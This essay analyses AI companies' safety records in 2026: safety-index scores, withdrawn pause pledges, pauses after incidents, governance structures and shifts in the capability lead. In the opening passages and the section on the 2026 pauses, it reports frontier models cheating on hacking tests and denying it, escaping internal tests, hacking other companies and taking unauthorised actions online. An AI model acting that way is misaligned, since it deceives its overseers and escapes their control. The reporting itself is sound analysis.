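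None of this makes the leaders' models safe. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks in July cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The worst known escapes have also happened at the companies with the best safety scores. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that both companies' agents took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

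These incidents don't show that the leaders are more reckless than the followers. An agent has to be very capable to break out of a test, and somebody has to notice and report it. A company with weaker models and poorer monitoring would have fewer escapes to announce, even if it took less care. Still, a careful company with very dangerous models may pose a greater risk of takeover at the moment than a careless company with weak ones.

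### Character or position

The leaders may score well because they are ahead. Being ahead brings scrutiny and lead time, and a frontier company also has the money for a large safety team and more dangers to test for. If a follower's model is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon, failing to test for that ability is a minor fault. On this view, most of the 1.5-point gap would close if a follower reached the frontier.

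Money can't fully explain the ranking. Google and Meta have made far larger profits than Anthropic, yet both score lower. Some of the practices that raise a company's score cost almost nothing and don't require a frontier model. Any company can publish a policy on how staff can report dangers and how it will protect them, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, though Google could easily afford to do the same.

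This argument works less well for Chinese companies. They have less reason to publish voluntary policies because they face binding domestic rules, and even draft regulations can affect how they behave. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. But the experts concluded that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. If that's right, a Chinese company that took the lead would be about as careful as its government required.

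Companies with nearly equal capabilities can differ a good deal in safety. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model on nearly all general benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. But Claude ranked first on safety, while Gemini trailed other frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. This suggests that being in front doesn't by itself make a company careful, though the comparison can't completely separate character from position because both companies were already leaders.

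A better test would follow one company as it approached the frontier. If position matters most, the company should become more careful as it catches up, even with the same people in charge, whereas if character matters most, its safety practice should stay roughly the same until the people change. The test would also have to account for any new laws. Nobody has run such a study, but Meta and xAI are close to natural experiments.

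Meta looks like good news for the view that position matters. By late 2025 the company that Scott Alexander had feared as a successor had published a safety framework. In 2026 it carried out more evaluations, both its own and outsiders', it was offering rewards to people who found catastrophic flaws in its models, and its framework included provisions on loss of control. It was the only follower to improve its score. If it kept gaining 0.22 points every seven months, the time between the two rounds of evidence, it would reach Google DeepMind's current score in a little under two years. (Two scores are far too few to justify a forecast, but this does suggest how quickly a follower could close the gap on paper.)

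But Meta changed in other ways over the same period. It reorganised its leadership, so it may have improved because the company's character changed. Like the three leaders and xAI, it also published a fuller framework as deadlines approached under European and American law. And it did least well at putting its policies into practice. The experts found its whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade someone to criticise it, and for suppressing dissent in other cases. So Meta is evidence that followers can improve, but it doesn't show that being closer to the front makes them improve.

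xAI is much harder to explain by position. In July 2025 its Grok 4 led several benchmarks for a few weeks, so the company had reached the frontier, with plenty of money and a very famous founder whom journalists watched constantly. If these things made companies careful, xAI should have improved. Instead, the Future of Life Institute advised it to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. Its overall score then fell by almost half. By 2026 it had a safety framework with thresholds for danger, but no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The experts also cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale, which mainly concerns misuse but is hardly a sign of a careful company.

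Someone who thinks position matters could fairly answer that a few weeks in front is too short for customers and regulators to have much influence, and that xAI then had to catch up again. But a company could still take the lead and build something dangerous before its new position made it more careful. Musk also helped found OpenAI, so he shares much of the background that supposedly made the first leaders unusual.

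Z.ai offers a third, weaker case. In August 2026 its GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in ability but far behind them on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. British testers found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Z.ai therefore seems to have caught up much faster in ability than in safety, perhaps partly because it is a follower. Giving a model away is a good way for a follower to win users, but the company cannot enforce any safeguards once people have downloaded the weights. If Z.ai took the lead, it might stop releasing its best models openly for business reasons, which would make it safer in that respect even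 if it cared no more about safety than it does now.

Being ahead probably accounts for some of the gap in care between leaders and followers, especially in expensive work such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The missing whistleblower policies and xAI's decline suggest that it doesn't account for all of it. How much less careful a new leader would be therefore depends heavily on which company took over. On the 2026 scores, replacing Google DeepMind with Meta would lower the leader's score by about 0.7 points, and replacing it with xAI would lower it by almost 1.4. Meta is improving, whereas xAI did not become more careful when it was at the frontier.

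## Whether the leaders keep their promises when it costs them

Some of the practices that earned today's leaders their better grades, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, require little sacrifice. A promise is more informative when keeping it would hurt the company that made it, which is the idea behind CSET's "costly signals".

Suppose an outsider sees a company keep a promise. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the company is careful become

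$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{careful})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{careless})}$$

Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% estimate that a company is careful. If careful and careless companies would both keep an easy promise 95% of the time, the estimate stays at 50% whether or not the company keeps it. But if the promise is hard to keep, and a careful company would keep it 80% of the time and a careless one 20%, a kept promise raises the estimate to 80% and a broken one lowers it to 20%.

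Real cases are harder to interpret. A company can withdraw a promise before it falls due, so nobody sees whether the company would have kept it. It can also make a sacrifice for safety that lawyers or customers would have forced on it anyway.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The word "implicitly" leaves a little room for argument, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,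 a statement welcoming British interest in such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. But Anthropic had already softened some details. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for more tests. In May 2025 it decided that the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the dangers in question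 mostly didn't depend on theft. These may be good reasons, but it is uncomfortable that Anthropic made this change in the same month it began applying ASL-3 to its models.

Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for every frontier developer. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its closest competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and it can't yet do the same. Neither condition looks likely to hold soon, because the leading American companies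 are a few months apart and xAI, for one, has no binding safety thresholds.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't say whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

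In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic is using the argument for keeping careful companies in front to justify a weaker promise. Fear that a careless company will take the lead can therefore make the current leader less careful, even if no such company ever does.

By Anthropic's account, its old policy worked while the requirements were manageable. The policy led the company to build filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be much harder. Outsiders would have learned the most from seeing it choose between pausing and breaking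 its word, but it never had to make that choice.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. That seems too strong, given the filters. Anthropic was also more open than it had to be. It could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would pass, but it says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's intent. However, Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further editions since February. With five editions in under five months, the policy is a poor guide to what the company will require of itself in 2028.

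### Two promises from OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. This demands more than a pause, since a company that pauses can start again. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and did not say who would judge whether a rival qualified. In its April 2026 principles, which no longer mention stepping aside, OpenAI describes itself as "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago", according to Euronews (2026). It also promises to be open about when and why its principles change. But the Charter was still on its website in June, so OpenAI had not formally repealed the old promise, and outsiders can't tell whether it is still in force.

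OpenAI had a good opportunity in 2026 to act on its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that by September OpenAI's leaders were publicly invoking the arrival of AGI. Two months later Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they wanted more care, had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not clearly ahead, or that it was not careful enough to qualify. Both replies are plausible, but any company in OpenAI's position could make them about any rival, so the promise was always easy to escape.

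OpenAI's tax filings show a smaller change. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's reported mission from year to year. It used to include building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but in 2024 OpenAI cut it to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, without mentioning safety. Keeping the word "safely" would have required almost no sacrifice, so its removal is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do under pressure.

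In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. AI companies are always short of chips, so keeping this pledge would leave fewer for product teams. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

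OpenAI never rewrote this pledge, so there is no later wording to compare with the original. The four years run until July 2027, so the company still has time to use the chips for alignment. But the words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which made it smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that fifth would be 2% of what it had at the end. Within ten months, OpenAI seems to have put its product teams ahead of even this smaller commitment.

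### Pledges to pause across the industry

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One expert on its panel noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The expert also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that Meta had backtracked too. The common reason was competition. The panel found similar conditions across the developers that let a company apply its rules less strictly if its competitors don't follow similar ones.

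Such conditions make one company's caution depend on another's. If Anthropic will wait only when OpenAI waits, and OpenAI will wait only when xAI does, then xAI effectively decides whether all three wait.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. A less worried panel might have called some of the changes sensible updates. Anthropic's policy, at least, is public, and its wording did change in the way the panel describes.

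The finding suggests that the leaders' advantage in written safety commitments was larger in 2024 than it is now. It doesn't show that the leaders are worse than the followers, because DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no safety framework and so have no promise to pause that they could break.

If competition really is the obstacle, a company should welcome laws that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic does fairly well on this test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on using AI to build its successors. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It has called for global institutions that could slow development, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, told his followers that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits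 in Massachusetts and other states. A company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass, so its lobbying when a law looks likely to pass is better evidence of its commitment than its essays.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, although neither had a promise in force that clearly required it.

According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face hack in July had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),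 the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Eleven days without training its best models must have set OpenAI back considerably. But even a careless company might have stopped, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, lawsuits were an obvious risk, and nobody could be sure that the next escape would be as mild. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after an alarming incident, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do after a worrying test result that only its own staff had seen.

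Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence of character because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

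The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders from the teams that build the models.

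Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably speak up if it were false. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing how Anthropic uses its chips. The transfers of staff are stronger evidence of a sacrifice, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and a company moving as fast as it could would want them building models.

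Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, adding some $70 billion to the value of a company worth about a trillion dollars, so investors probably didn't think it was giving up a great deal. They may have concluded that the delay would cost little, or that a cautious Anthropic was less likely to be the next company in court. The rise fits the critics' view that a reputation for safety is a commercial asset. It also means that Anthropic hasn't yet shown what it would do if waiting made its share price fall.

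In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next training run without having promised to. Written pledges have been a poor guide to conduct. But nobody can plan around an unpromised pause, and a rival that might be willing to wait for Anthropic can't know when Anthropic will start again. After the first slowdowns that summer, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

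### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The group used a computer model of AI research in which better AI systems speed up the work of building the next ones. The estimate is so low because Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping its research. During the six weeks its staff and its existing models keep looking for better methods, and the new model will benefit from whatever they find. The main thing missing is the extra help that the new model would have given them. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, being without it for 42 days would cost

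$$0.06 \times 42 \approx 2.5 \text{ days}$$

of progress. Lifland thinks that the group's model slightly underestimates the delay, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the picture.

Anthropic's other experiment should have more effect. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making AI more capable. If the company kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. As before, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

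Amodei had argued in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. 37 days is about a tenth of a year, and two or three days is less than a hundredth. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

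These estimates measure how much later dangerous systems arrive, not what the delay costs Anthropic or how it affects safety. The company could lose six weeks of sales from a better model and delay dangerous systems by only two days. Better protection against theft would also be valuable even if the model arrived on the same date. Still, Anthropic chose a delay that let its research continue, and stopping that research would have been the larger sacrifice.

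Amodei has made a larger promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise requires no sacrifice today, and Anthropic alone would decide whether its beliefs had changed. Its managers would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

### Staff who left and staff who stayed

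People inside the companies see decisions that outsiders never hear about. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, more than 110 million people viewed his post, though X counts views rather than separate people.

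Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

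Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of these models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

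That debate affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for holding back general release. Keeping a powerful model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company can still use it for research, so it loses sales while keeping much of its technical advantage. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Testimony like this is good evidence that the leaders fall short of what their own experts think is needed, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with other companies. A follower with no real safety team has no safety researchers to resign in protest, so it can look calm because nobody there was worried. The people who speak out are also unrepresentative. Those who leave tend to be the most alarmed, while those who stay may own very valuable shares that give them reason to be hopeful. Hubinger's statement is striking partly because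 he had that reason to be hopeful and published his estimate weeks before his employer went public.

In September, OpenAI also brought back Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, to serve on its board and safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, by November he thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. OpenAI would not have chosen him if it wanted only reassurance. What he can achieve depends on how much power the board has.

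### Whether legal structure can hold a mission in place

Founders who fear that money will change their company can try to use its legal structure to protect its mission. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, but capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit's board in control.

That board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had every legal right to act, but it couldn't run an AI company without staff or computing power, and it had not won over the people who supplied them. (The directors said that Altman had not been candid with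 them and did not cite a specific danger, so the episode was not a clean test of whether they could have enforced a pause.)

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, removing its profit caps and becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the change, made it a condition that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee, which Christiano has joined, can stop a release.

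On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than most companies have. But the Foundation now owns a very valuable stake in OpenAI, and the value of its charitable work rises with the company's success. Within the company, the leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review dangerous models. The index's experts want the leadership to give up that power.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. It added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, it gave public investors almost no control. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except the directors the Trust elects, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure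 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

A fund manager therefore can't replace Amodei for delaying a model. This removes one of the pressures that critics blame for making companies careless. But it protects the decision-makers without binding them to any particular decision. Under the company's policy, the board must approve changes but only has to consult the Trust. Anthropic followed these rules when it gave up its promise to pause.

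Control of the votes doesn't remove the need for money either. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and it must earn or borrow that money. It would still have to pay if a long pause cut its revenue. Employees who hold shares can also leave, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do after its board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

The founders' control is less secure over a long timeline. It ends if the holding company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that fewer than three remained would be far below 0.1% after two years but about 29% after fifteen. The 5% rate is invented, and founders who quarrel may well leave together, which would raise the later figure. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

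Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. Google bought it in 2014, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that years of talks about giving it more independence had failed. The index's experts could not tell which body inside the company, if any, could halt a release against its executives' wishes. Demis Hassabis may sincerely want to pause near superintelligence, but he would need Google's agreement.

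### Drift without a change of leader

None of these promises lasted the fifteen years of the late scenario. OpenAI's pledge of computing power seems to have failed within ten months. Anthropic's promise to pause on its own lasted two years and five months, only a little longer than the short timeline in this debate. OpenAI's promise to help a rival stayed in its principles for eight years before the company left it out, perhaps because nothing had tested it. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military work.

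Other evidence counts against a steady decline. The leaders' overall scores on the index hardly changed between its last two editions, and the leaders did more to slow themselves down in the autumn of 2026 than in any earlier year. They may have become more willing to act but less willing to make binding commitments. However, their models have also become much more dangerous since 2023, so they could be making more effort than they did then and still fall further short of what the danger requires.

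The earlier example shows how much drift could matter. In it, today's leaders score 6 out of 10 for care, their possible replacements average 4, and the chance of a change of leader is 10% over two years and 60% over fifteen. Suppose that today's leaders also lose a tenth of a point each year, while the replacements' average stays at 4.

| | No drift | Drift of 0.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected care if AGI arrives in 2 years | 5.8 | 5.6 |
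| Expected care if AGI arrives in 15 years | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Care in 15 years if today's leaders are certain to keep their place | 6.0 | 4.5 |

With drift, waiting lowers the expected score by about 1.4 points instead of 1, and some of that loss occurs even if nobody overtakes today's leaders. Keeping them in front for the whole fifteen years raises the score by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 if they had stayed as careful as they were. Someone can consistently fear a late arrival because leaders grow careless, but that fear gives them little reason to help today's companies stay ahead.

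These figures favour the replacements by assuming that they don't drift. Competition can also make a leader less careful before anyone overtakes it. Anthropic's 2023 promise set a standard for its own models regardless of what other developers did, but much of its present policy depends on what they do. Under a policy like that, a careless follower that catches up makes the leader less likely to wait, even if the follower never takes the lead.

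## How likely the lead is to change hands

A careless developer can make the leader less cautious without overtaking it, but the main fear about a late AGI is that such a developer takes the lead. The lead has changed hands often in recent years, but most of those changes don't matter here because they were among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Who has led since 2016

In 2016 no AI model was general in today's sense. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players that March, but it could only play Go. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and language models then became the main route to general ability. Google's BERT (2018), OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and Google's PaLM (2022) were each arguably the best language model of their day. It is hard to say exactly who led when, because companies used different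 tests and kept some of their best models private.

Google's own research teams, which were not set up out of worry about AGI, built BERT and PaLM before Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023. So before 2023, the lead did not belong only to organisations founded out of that worry.

The record is clearer from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 show which company had the highest score on its index at each point. Each row below lists a model that moved the lead from one company to another.

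| Date | Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
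| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

That is nine changes of company. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since raised the record to 169 and 174, which brings the total to at least eleven changes, or about one every three months since February 2024. Bogaart and colleagues noted in July 2026 that GPT-4 had led for roughly a year and that no later model had led for much more than three months. Still, OpenAI held the record on about 80% of the days between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, Anthropic on 16% and Google DeepMind on 3%. Some of the changes also rest on margins too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range for its score was almost seven points wide.

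Any other company came closest to the lead in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 and OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data put Grok 4 slightly above OpenAI's o3, so xAI may have led for the four weeks before GPT-5 came out. Elon Musk has long feared AGI, so even then the lead would have stayed with companies whose founders were worried about it, but that is little reassurance given xAI's safety record.

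Other rankings look less favourable to the three leaders. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, American and Chinese models have traded first place in performance rankings several times since the start of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model that February. Stanford used Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers they prefer. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was three points below OpenAI's o1, and every record-holder since 2023 has been American. Voters may not notice that one model is better at research mathematics or long programming tasks. Those abilities are probably more relevant to takeover than pleasing voters, so Epoch AI's index seems the better guide here.

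### How far behind the followers are

A gap in months usually means the time since the leaders reached the level a follower has just reached. The figures below come from interpolating between Epoch AI's published record scores, using each follower's best model up to September 2026.

| Follower | Best model | Score | Released | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | July 2026 | 5 |
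| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | August 2026 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | August 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | August 2026 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | August 2026 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | June 2026 | 7 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | April 2026 | 16 |

Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model. Epoch AI had found in May that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. The gaps may have grown since the summer, because the record has risen by more than eleven points and the followers would have needed strong new models to keep pace.

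That summer Google, one of today's leaders, was no closer to the front than the best followers. Its top model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, just below Kimi K3. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the frontier on its own index had grown from two companies to six in six weeks. Z.ai, xAI, Meta and Moonshot had joined OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google had not. By October Google was ahead of Moonshot on that index.

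The estimated gap also depends on whether one measures it backward or forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, puts Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking method. Looking forward, it projects from trend lines that Chinese developers will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months later. The blogger thinks even this understates the American lead, partly because American companies were holding back stronger models and partly because their more thorough safety testing may delay each release by another month.

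Sources also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. A US government centre that tests AI models said it was, and judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as good as the eight-month-old GPT-5. The Decoder, which suspects the centre of a political agenda, points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. Epoch AI's scores for the two models are within a point of each other, so the centre seems to be right about that model at least. Extrapolation doesn't settle the matter, because scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch AI's.

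A follower several months behind can still take the lead soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored almost seven points below GPT-4 in July 2023, but Anthropic took the record less than eight months later. Followers can also fall further behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was about one point below the record in July 2024, but its next major model, Llama 4, was nearly twelve points below the record in April 2025.

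### What keeps a leader in front

Money is the leaders' most obvious advantage, because frontier models need enormous numbers of chips. In 2025 private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* The real difference is smaller, because these figures exclude Chinese government funds that also invest in AI. Money gives the leaders little advantage over Meta or xAI, which can also raise tens of billions of dollars.

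Experienced staff are scarce and know which plausible ideas have already failed, but they can take that knowledge to a new employer. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded in early 2025, released a model in July 2026 that was about ten months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. If its founders come from a leading company, a new company can get within a year of the leaders in about a year and a half. The United States may also be finding it harder to attract such people. Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) reports that fewer AI experts are moving there.

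AI that speeds up AI research could be a leader's most important advantage. Suppose a leader's newest system makes its research ten times as fast, and the nearest follower needs five months to build an equally good system. In those five months the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in fifty. Once the follower speeds up too, it is still five months behind, but that gap now represents more than four years of research at the old pace. A new idea or a large investment would then be much less likely to close the gap, though stealing the leader's model might. Whoever leads when this speedup begins could therefore stay ahead.

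### What could unseat one

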